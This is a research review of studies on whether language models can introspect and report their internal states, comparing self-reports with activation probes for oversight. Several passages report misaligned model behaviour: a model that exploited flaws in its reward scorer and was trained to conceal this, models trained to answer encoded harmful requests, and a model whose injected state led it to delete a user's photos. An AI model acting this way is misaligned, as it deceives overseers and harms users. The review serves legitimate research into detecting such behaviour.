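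A *Latent Introspection* researcher replied in a comment that the injection is turned off before the model answers. This reduces noise and rules out the simplest form of leakage, in which an active injection makes the concept's name more likely. But uncertainty may still affect the answers. In the paper's controls, injections moved the answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

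Another way to avoid a bias towards "yes" is to ask where the injection was. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which it was. They compared the answers with a probe on the same trials, at several stages of the model's training:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
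|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. So early in training, the activations contained the location in a form that a simple probe could read, but the model could not report it. The finished model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so a poor result in one setup does not show a general inability. The probe beat guessing even on a network with random weights, so this information is unusually easy to find, and reporting it correctly does not show broad self-knowledge. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also reports that three smaller models located injections more often than chance.

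A model that correctly reports an injected concept may have detected only that its state is unusual, not that someone altered it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even after the researchers had explained the difference. Detecting unusual states could still be useful for oversight, but a money-mule message need not put a model into one.

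Singh and colleagues also show why self-reports need a text-only baseline. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations for sentences about right and wrong conduct. The models could have done this by judging the sentences, without any access to their activations. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

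### An injected state that changes behaviour but goes unreported

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested a direction that other researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. He added it to the activations of three open models while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. He then asked the models what had changed, offering five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

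The injection also changed the model's answer to the task, so the model might work out its state by rereading that answer. To control for this, Ferrara showed the model the same altered answer without the injection and compared the two reports. The injection made almost no difference to the reports. Qwen2.5-32B never chose "pain" in the 2,880 trials where the pain direction was injected. All 17,640 reports from its standard form, including those for other injections and controls, stated that nothing had changed.

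The state was still present when the models answered. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% when only the altered text was available. The state also affected what the models did. Given a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that switched on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and 16–29% with the sadness direction.

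Asking the models while the injection was still active made little difference. At about the strength used in the original research, no model reported pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At higher strengths, the replies often became incoherent or self-critical, and the models wrote similarly when judging someone else's neutral text.

"Pain" may have been a poor label for the state. When Ferrara had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain. A poor label could explain why the models did not choose the "pain" option, but not why they so often answered that nothing had changed. The experiment clearly shows a probe succeeding where a self-report fails, though with an artificial state rather than a harmful category in a message.

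### Questions that change the state

Asking about a state can also disturb it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied states that arose in ordinary conversations rather than injected ones. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, then asked each model to rate itself on these from 0 to 9 after every turn of 100 conversations. They compared the ratings with the probe readings, so the right answers were less certain than in an injection experiment.

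The rating question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the score after the user's next ordinary message. A question about the length of the model's last reply moved it just as much. Where ratings and probe scores were positively related, scores taken before the rating question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and scores taken after it explained 13.6%.

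Steering along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings depended partly on the activations. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better. This is a reason for the messaging company to read the harm probe before asking the model about a message, since a probe that reads the activations afterwards may detect an effect of the question.

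### Whether training reveals access or creates it

Training can make self-reports far more accurate. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to report concepts injected at a single token. Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials (0.4%). After training on 40 concepts, it detected and named 85% of 20 new concepts at the best injection strength, and 70% across all strengths. False alarms fell from 4 in 60 control trials to none.

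The trained model still detected injections more reliably than it named them. It reported an injection of a new concept 95% of the time at every strength, but its naming rate fell from 85% to 55% as the strength increased.

The improvement could mean that the model already had access to the information and learned to report it, or that training created a new mechanism for reporting it. Macar and colleagues favour the first explanation for Gemma. They trained only one fixed vector, which they added to the model's activations, and detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. Injections remained easiest to detect at much the same layers, which suggests that the vector strengthened an existing mechanism. The prompt in *Latent Introspection* is stronger evidence that some access already exists, because it improved the reports without changing the model's weights.

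Ferrara's results suggest the opposite. He trained small add-on networks, called adapters, to report injected states. On new tasks, they reported the states from their training data with 100% accuracy. But when he trained adapters on six states and tested them on five others, using the same question as in training, they named the new states correctly in only 0–6% of trials. Qwen2.5-7B's adapter called sadness "pain" every time. The training never rewarded the new labels, so the adapters may have learned to choose only from the six labels used in training.

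An adapter like this resembles a probe that outputs a word. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the original model could use it in a report. Rivera's result is more convincing because the model named concepts that were not in its training data. However, all his vectors came from prompts asking about a single word, so the model may have learned to read only that kind of vector.

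Training a model to report a harm also requires examples of the correct report. For the tactic of small favours, someone would have to write the description that the model was supposed to provide.

### What a "no" is worth

The value of a "no" depends on how often the model says "yes" when the state is present. Let H be the share of injections that a model reports and F its false-alarm rate. If an injection was as likely as not before anyone asked, the chance that there was one despite a "no" is

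P(injection | "no") = (1 − H) / [(1 − H) + (1 − F)]

The table applies this to figures from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Macar and colleagues, and Rivera, and counts any failure to report an injection as a "no".

| Model and condition | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none | Chance of an injection after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% | 50% |
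| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, unmodified | 10.8% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-7B, after training | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Without special prompts or training, a "no" from these models is almost no evidence that a state is absent. When false alarms are rare, a "yes" is much stronger evidence that the state is present, even if the explanation that follows is wrong. After training, a "no" can be strong evidence, but only about states similar to those in the training data.

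None of these studies measured how often a model reports a harmful category that its activations represent while it reads an ordinary message. Until someone does, the value of H in the formula is unknown, and a model's statement that nothing registered as wrong should barely change the company's estimate. A model can answer "Is this message a scam?" by examining the message again, without reporting on its own state, so it could fail every injection test and still answer that question correctly.

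## Whether a model can state the rule behind a category it uses

The messaging company's model might flag money-mule messages correctly and still be unable to say what they have in common. This can happen to people too. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber showed that people unconsciously learn the patterns of an artificial grammar (Ma and Xu, 2025, *Implicit In-Context Learning*). In a later study, people learned rules for sorting coloured shapes, but their descriptions were generally less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*).

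To test whether a language model can state a rule it uses, researchers choose a hidden rule, teach the model to sort items by it, check that the model sorts new items correctly, and then ask it for the rule. The model's answer can differ from the hidden rule or from the rule it actually follows, and these are separate failures.

### ArticulateRules

The best-known test of whether a model can state the rule it uses is ArticulateRules, which Sherburn and colleagues mostly completed by June 2023. GPT-3 learned to sort inputs by ten kinds of rule, but for seven of those kinds it never stated the rule, even after training on correct explanations.

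Each item was a string of five words or numbers. Ordinary strings often fit several rules, so the researchers also altered some of them in 15 ways. For example, if the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only a string with "DOG" shows whether capital letters matter. A stated rule counted as correct if it described the model's behaviour across a wide range of strings, even if the researchers had intended a different rule.

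The alterations also showed how hard it is to know which rule a model has learned. When the researchers trained GPT-3 without one kind of alteration, added formatting marks, it correctly sorted more than 90% of strings with those marks for only three of the ten kinds of rule. It may have been following a rule close to the intended one but harder to put into words.

The models recognised the rule more easily than they stated it. After further training, GPT-3 picked the right rule from two options more often than chance for nine of the ten kinds of rule, but passed 90% for only four. On the three kinds of rule it was best at sorting by, GPT-4 always picked the right option, compared with 72% when it had to write the rule itself.

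### A stated rule can match the answers and still be wrong

Loo and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately. They showed GPT-4 sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", each labelled by whether it fitted an invented word, "wudsy". After each set, GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label the next set.

For 34 rules that combined features with "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But by the end it had stated the true rule, or an equivalent, in only 44.1% of cases. When the rule was "blue or small", for example, it answered "small (triangle or rectangle)". The examples usually contained enough information, since a program that searched through possible logical rules found the true rule from the same examples in 82.4% of cases.

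The high agreement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote each rule before it labelled the objects and may simply have followed what it had just written. Towards the end of each list, it also labelled fewer objects correctly when it had to explain itself (93.4%) than when it did not (98.7%), so the rules it wrote down seem to have been worse than whatever it used without them. If the messaging company made its model explain each decision first, a poor explanation could therefore make detection worse.

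Another 78 rules compared objects with each other (for example, "same colour as a triangle"), and GPT-4 never stated any of them correctly. But it labelled only about 70% of the objects correctly, so it may not have learned these rules.

Ma and Xu compared two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on artificial languages. In one experiment, the models read short texts containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the rest had irregular endings. The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns and explained how they had chosen them.

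| | Used "-ka" for new nouns | Runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five regular nouns of nine | 75.6% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini, three regular nouns of nine | 56.7% | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, five regular nouns of nine | 41.7% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, three regular nouns of nine | 5.0% | 0 of 15 |

With three regular nouns, the o3-mini runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending also tended to use it more (a correlation of 0.66). GPT-4o sometimes used "-ka" but never identified it as regular.

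This difference between the models did not hold in a second experiment, where they judged whether sentences followed a grammar. GPT-4o described the word order but not which words belonged together, and its judgements had the same gap. The other model, o3-mini, rejected nearly every sentence, and in many runs its stated rule was to accept only exact matches with the examples. This rule was poor, but it accurately described the model's judgements. With only 30 runs per model in the first experiment and 20 in the second, these results cannot show that one model is generally better at stating its own rules.

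In both studies, the examples were in the prompt or earlier in the conversation. A model could therefore have worked out a rule by rereading them, even if it had sorted the items some other way.

### Describing behaviour learned in training

A model that learned the rule through fine-tuning cannot reread the examples, but some models can still describe what they learned. Lindsey cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as "risk-seeking". Macar and colleagues report that, in the same line of work, a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

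A model might guess such answers from common sense, so Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to weigh the attributes of each option by randomly generated amounts. The models reported those amounts accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a replication on models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the largest showed signs of reporting the random preferences.

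That model also learned the behaviour before it could report it accurately. Between early and later training, its performance on the task rose modestly, to 0.92, while the accuracy of its self-reports rose sharply, to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Experiments that removed the effects of training layer by layer suggest that the preferences had to reach the right layers before the model could report them. So a model that cannot state a rule soon after learning it may be able to do so after more training on the same task.

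Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small adapter could make a model adopt a new behaviour and describe it. A single vector added to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. However, each task had its own independent representation, and the ability to describe one behaviour did not extend to all of them.

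Models are much worse at describing behaviours that appear only in certain conditions, as they do under a category-based rule. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted hundreds of behaviours in separate copies of a model, including some with a narrow condition, such as introducing errors only when fixing spelling. Without help, models of three sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained one adapter on many of these copies to make each describe its own behaviour. On behaviours that were not in the adapter's training, the success rate was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

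Even with the adapter, the models described effects better than causes. One model had learned 52 ways to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, and training had discouraged it from admitting to them. It admitted to 2 without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never said that it was trying to score well. Other models had learned to answer harmful requests that were encoded. For seven of the nine encodings, the researchers could identify from the models' reports that the models would answer harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the encoding.

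Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same adapter on eight other fine-tuned models and found that 59% of its responses described distinctive behaviours that the models did not have. They built an alternative that uses the model's own training data. They find a direction by taking the difference of class means between that data and ordinary prompts, then train an adapter that keeps the model's activations close to this direction while it describes itself. This reduced the share of such responses to 29%. When they used a random direction instead, the model did not report the behaviour.

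The information was present in the activations, but the model did not use it in its unaided reports. The adapter still did not have to produce a full rule. For one model that had learned to switch to French whenever a prompt contained a particular marker, the target report was only that it switched to French. For the messaging company, the equivalent would be a model that reports treating some messages as suspicious without saying which ones.

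Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained to predict its own tendencies ended up partly describing the model it had been before training. On one test, its self-reports became more accurate, but so did a prediction based on the average behaviour of other models, because training had made the model more typical. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training and compare the new self-reports with that measurement.

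### Following a ban without listing it

Training can even make a rule harder to report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Arin Agarwal fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. One version learned by imitating recipes that used substitutes, and another received a reward for each banned ingredient it left out. Neither version was told about the ban.

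| Measure, on 100 new dishes | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when choosing its own ingredients | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Includes at least one when saying what a chef would use | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Average number named, out of five, when listing what it avoids but a chef would use | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The second row helps to explain the third. The models had learned to avoid the word "butter" even when describing someone else's cooking, rather than learning "I don't use butter, though other cooks do". The reward made this worse because it penalised only the words, whereas the imitated recipes still contained other knowledge about food.

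In another test, however, self-report was more accurate than the probes. Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use in each dish and compared its answer with the recipe it then wrote. The answers were 87.8% accurate in predicting whether each of the five ingredients would be missing, compared with 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient.

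Both results can hold because the two questions require different answers. The model only has to list ingredients to say what it would use, and its habit of leaving out butter affects that list just as it affects the recipe. It can answer correctly even if it hasn't learned that a ban exists. But it can't say what it avoids without writing words that training taught it not to write. Similarly, the messaging company's model might correctly predict which messages it would flag and still fail to describe the category.

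The probe comparison has two weaknesses. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in its data. A model that leaves all five ingredients out of about 90% of dishes would omit garlic far more often, so the model may not have been following the ban when the 87.8% was measured. The probe's lead over guessing came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, which some cuisines use much more than others, so the probe may have been detecting the type of dish.

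Agarwal also tried adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the 900 training recipes. The model still named only 0.16 banned ingredients on average, although it did better when the question mentioned that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients. More examples might have worked.

### Teaching a model a new word

In neologism learning, researchers ask a model to describe a new word without ever giving the model a description of it. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and feeds that list into its first layer when the token appears. Hewitt and colleagues added one new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only the new token's embedding.

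Suppose the concept is flattery. The training examples are ordinary questions followed by "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. Each comes with a flattering answer and the model's usual one. Training looks for the embedding e that makes the following average as small as possible:

average over examples of loss(question, flattering answer, usual answer; e)

The loss falls as the flattering answer becomes more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the usual answer. The researchers used 2,100 examples for each of seven concepts. Then they asked the model what the new word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by starting its reply with "Ok, ~ responses are characterized by" and letting it continue.

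To check a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how the answers changed. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the distance between the model's usual answers and the training examples that the definition covers:

score = (result with the definition − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

For the word that stood for one-sentence answers, the model's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. Replies to requests for "a lack answer" averaged 15.8 sentences, so the synonym "lack" scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%. A score can exceed 100% if the effect is stronger than in the training examples.

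| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Long descriptions often worked about as well as the word itself, but Gemma had help writing them. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Some of those answers may have shown the behaviour instead of describing it, and Gemini could have picked it up from there. Gemma had also clearly learned to use the word "like" more often, but could give only a weak account of doing so.

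*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, says that nobody yet knows when such descriptions will succeed. It says they may be less likely to succeed when no particular words define the concept. The tactic of small favours is such a concept, since messages that use it could be about almost anything.

### Synonyms that only models understand

Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they have the right effect on a model but people see no connection in meaning. "Lack" affected Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as Gemma. When the researchers asked Gemini for "a lack answer", its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. According to the blog post, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may capture something about the training examples that the researchers' own label missed.

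Other odd synonyms probably reflect the word that training started from more than anything the model learned. Training has to start from some embedding, and the researchers used the embedding of "accurate" for the three concepts about length and that of "single" for the rest. The synonyms for short answers were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and those for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Starting from several unrelated words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would help to separate the effect of the starting word from what the model learned.

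Plug-in evaluation also tests only whether a definition works on a model. If the company's model defined a harmful category with a machine-only synonym, the definition might pass the test perfectly even though a human reviewer would learn nothing from it. A useful definition would also have to let a person sort new messages correctly.

### Whether every category fits into words

A model may also fail to state a rule because no short statement captures the category. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of a judgement written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had voted on, accepted or given prizes to. They used several automatic methods to generate criteria that might explain those choices, and a language model to score the texts against them. They then compared predictions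 based on criteria, including some that a program could check, with predictions from a model trained on the texts themselves.

The criteria captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict in code, maths, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers also estimated what further searching might add, based on how often the last round still produced new criteria. Even with that addition, the criteria predicted less than the full model, and the gap tended to be larger where more people had taken part in the judgement.

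Spangher and colleagues did not study harmful content, and they do not claim that the gap consists of knowledge that is impossible to put into words. But if judgements of harm resemble judgements of humour, a probe trained on examples could catch cases that a written policy misses, and so could an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples.

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for inventing new words, hold that machines and people divide the world into different concepts. To the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts, they reply that systems better than people at a task are likely to widen the gap. Their best evidence is a chess study in which Schut and colleagues extracted unnamed concepts, new to human players, from the program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four leading grandmasters.

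They also warn that a familiar label can hide differences between a model's category and ours. Researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, although what it tracked probably differed from our concept of sentiment in systematic ways. A separate label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind readers of the difference. Similarly, a direction that researchers call "harmfulness" may include messages that no person would consider harmful and leave out others that everyone would.

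## Where probes and the model's own answers disagree

Judging a single item is easier for a model than stating the rule behind its judgements. It also lets researchers compare a probe's output directly with the model's answer to a plain question about the same item. Three studies did this with harmless labels. The labels were whether a conclusion follows from its premises (Villuri and colleagues), what a request would require (Choo and colleagues), and how strongly a reader stresses each word when reading a sentence aloud (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026, *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*).

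| What the label describes | Model | Items | Help with the question | Probe's accuracy | Answer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conclusion follows | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,200 conclusions | None | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| What a request requires (eight classes) | Llama-3.1-8B | 920 requests | Definitions and four labelled examples | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| How strongly a reader stresses a word (three levels) | Qwen3.8 27B | About 90,000 words | 500 labelled sentences | 66.7% | 62.0% |

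The probe did better in all three, but much of its lead has explanations other than an inability to put the information into words.

### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues took their 1,200 conclusions from 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out on 20 topics. The edit that made a conclusion false usually reversed its meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200 and to 503 more false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Changing the order of the two options in the question made no difference.

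The probe used logistic regression on one layer. The researchers trained it on 29 patterns, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every pattern, so it could not succeed by memorising arguments. Its AUROC was 0.964. Counting the words shared by a conclusion and its premises gave 0.759, and a classifier using a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

To find where the model lost this information, the researchers examined the last step before the answer. If the model can only answer YES or NO, its choice depends on one number, the margin:

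m = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above 0. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1. The margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four. With a threshold of 3 instead of 0, every answer would be right.

Qwen's margins followed this pattern less closely. They averaged 4.6 standard deviations above 0, and none was negative. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised accuracy on new patterns to 81.0%, closing 31 percentage points of the 40-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Most of the gap therefore came from the threshold, and anyone who can see the model's scores for YES and NO could close that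 part without a probe.

Better elicitation had a similar effect. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average margin to almost exactly 0 while largely preserving the ranking, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. When the model could write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's.

The threshold problem also appeared with other prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from 0 (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. However, when the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, no threshold could fix the answers. In one such test, a 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards.

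Larger models had less information that only a probe could recover:

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Margin's AUROC | Accuracy of free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.964 | 0.887 | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.989 | 0.979 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.989 | 0.980 | 84.8% |

The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to the 8B model's margins gave 94.2% accuracy. The probe still added a little, as it was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

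For the same reason, the messaging company's model might answer "no" whenever it is asked whether a message is a scam. If its margins already rank money-mule messages above ordinary ones, it needs a new threshold. If the probe ranks the messages well and the margins don't, that is stronger evidence that the model represents the harm but can't use that representation in its answers. If both rank them poorly, the model may have no usable representation of the harm.

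### Plausible conclusions and valid ones

The probe could have reached its high AUROC even if the model did not check the logic, because a false conclusion may sound less plausible than a true one. Villuri and colleagues tested this by training two ablated probes, one on inputs with the premises deleted and the other on inputs with the premises replaced by those of a different argument.

The probe's AUROC was 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with the wrong ones, and still 0.817 with none. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen, so much of what the probe detected must have been how plausible the conclusion was.

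The probe's score without the premises depended heavily on how the false conclusion differed from the true one. When the false conclusion negated the true one, the probe scored 0.933 without the premises. When it used the same words in swapped roles, as in "the module builds the application" instead of "the application builds the module", the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model did compare conclusions with premises, and the evidence is clearest for swapped roles, where a conclusion's plausibility is a weak guide to whether it is true.

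The grid task removes this clue because every false end position is the true end position of another path. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three steps, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the full probe's was 0.704. This lead of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task, so a threshold does not explain all of the disagreement. Neither detector was very good, however.

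A harm probe could rely on plausibility in a similar way. It might give a high score to an offer of £200 because such offers are usually suspicious, without representing what the sender wants the student to do. The company could test for this by hiding the earlier messages in a conversation and checking whether the score changes.

Villuri and colleagues also warn against drawing inferences from text that a model writes freely. When they had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features, such as the answer's length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better.

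### Unequal supervision

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the probe learns what the researchers mean by a category from labelled examples, while the model has to work it out from a short prompt. The gap between their results may therefore reflect how well the researchers explained the task.

This objection applies strongly to *Structured but Silent*. Choo and colleagues gave each request three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it would change something in the outside world. They counted an answer as correct only if it got all three labels right.

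| Model | Probe | Verbal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

Choo and colleagues also trained three text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 labelled requests as the probes. These classifiers reached 83.3–86.0%, well above all the verbal answers. For Llama, training on labelled text alone was therefore enough to close as much as 18 points of the 26-point gap between the probe and the verbal answers.

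The size of Llama's gap also depended on the label. Its verbal answers about whether a request would change something were 98.0% accurate, compared with 99.2% for the probe. For whether a request needs outside information, the figures were 78.8% and 97.3%. The second label depends partly on where the researchers draw the line between what a model should know and what it should look up, and 1,600 examples may convey that line better than a definition.

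The activations clearly helped on 220 requests with misleading wording. One stated that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, then asked how many it listed. The title suggests a need to check live stock, but the request already gives the answer. The probes got all three labels right for 58–62% of these requests, compared with 36–39% for the text-only classifiers. However, Choo and colleagues compared the probes with the model's verbal answers only on the 920 ordinary requests.

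Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give the fullest reply to the objection. They trained a probe on about 116,000 sentences, using labels from audiobook recordings in which software had scored each word's emphasis from its pitch, loudness and length. They see the probe as a measuring instrument whose training doesn't change the language model. In their view, training it on fewer sentences would therefore make the measurement less precise without making the comparison fairer.

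A probe can learn part of a task by itself, for example that readers rarely stress "the". To measure how much, researchers trained the same kind of probe on the model's embedding layer, which encodes each word without its context. That probe was 62.9% accurate, compared with 66.7% for the probe on the best layer. Both probes had the same training data, so the difference must come from what the model computes about context.

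The researchers also tried to improve the model's answers. Adding 500 labelled sentences to the prompt raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 62.0%, the same as giving every word its most common label. Recalibrating the model's scores for the three levels, similar to moving the threshold in the logic task, raised accuracy only to 62.3%. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest, or which word in each pair has more emphasis, worked no better.

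Overall accuracy hides part of what the examples achieved. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also looked at words that readers stress in some sentences and not in others, and measured how well each method separated the two uses of the same word:

| Method | AUROC within the same word |
|---|---|
| Probe on the embedding layer | 0.52 |
| Model's answer, no examples | 0.53 |
| Model's answer, 500 examples | 0.63 |
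| Probe on the best layer | 0.69 |

Without examples, the model's answers contained almost no information about context. With 500, they covered about 63% of the distance between the two probes.

The embedding-layer test is good evidence against the charge that the probe created the information itself. It doesn't show that the model was unable to report that information, because the probe learned from more than 200 times as many sentences as the prompt contained, and the researchers did not fine-tune Qwen to give the labels. They think the most likely explanation for the gap is that the model describes a plausible way to read the sentence, while the labels record how one person actually read it.

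A probe trained on labelled data can still be less accurate than the model's own answers. In the recipe study, the model's answers predicted the missing ingredients better than any trained probe did.

### Separate directions for knowing and saying

Another way to make the comparison more equal is to train a "knowledge probe" to predict the truth and a "verbalization probe" to predict what the model will say. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, did this with 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. One unsolvable problem was to count the licence plates with two different letters, given that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B calculated an answer anyway. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe predicted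 that the model would treat it as solvable.

Across seven models, the knowledge probes had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.87, and the verbalization probes between 0.83 and 0.94. The two directions were related but distinct, with a cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.65 (angles of about 75 to 50 degrees).

Calling the first direction "knowledge" is generous. The probe was trained on labels for whether each problem was solvable, and its AUROC of 0.66 for Llama suggests that it recovered this only weakly. The researchers also didn't ask the models a separate question about solvability. They labeled what a model had said by having another language model read its worked solution and judge whether the solution treated the problem as unsolvable.

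The standard prompt asked only for a solution. When Xiros and colleagues changed it to allow "unsolvable" as an answer, the models gave that answer more often for unsolvable problems and rarely for solvable ones. For Gemma 4 31B, the new prompt changed the verbalization probe's prediction but not the knowledge probe's in 34.6% of cases, and the reverse in 6.6%. So in many of the original failures, the model could have said that the problem was unsolvable but did not volunteer it.

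The researchers then steered the models. Qwen3-4B recognised more unsolvable problems when they added the two directions together only at tokens where the knowledge probe favoured "unsolvable". Without that restriction, strong steering made it give up on roughly 60–80% of the solvable problems. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' scores but not how often the models called a problem unsolvable. At least in those two models, the directions may accompany the decision without causing it.

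### Asking directly about harm

Asking a model directly whether content is harmful can work better than using a classifier on the model's internal states. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, whether inputs from five collections were harmful. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 82.9% to 86.7%, compared with 73.3% to 75.8% for an existing detector trained on the same models' hidden states. Wang and colleagues also found that a direct question did better than their probes on plain harmful requests.

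These scores cover only one design of hidden-state detector, and the comparison did not match false-alarm rates. But they show that a detector that reads hidden states can miss harm that the model would identify when asked.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector from the models' output scores. It compares how likely a model is to begin its reply with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but", and with an agreement, such as "Of course":

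harm score = average log-probability of refusal openings − average log-probability of agreement openings

This resembles the margin between YES and NO, except that the model never has to answer a question about harm. The detector's F1 was between 78.6% and 86.1%, often close to that of the direct question. As in the logic task, the output scores already contained much of the useful information.

### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

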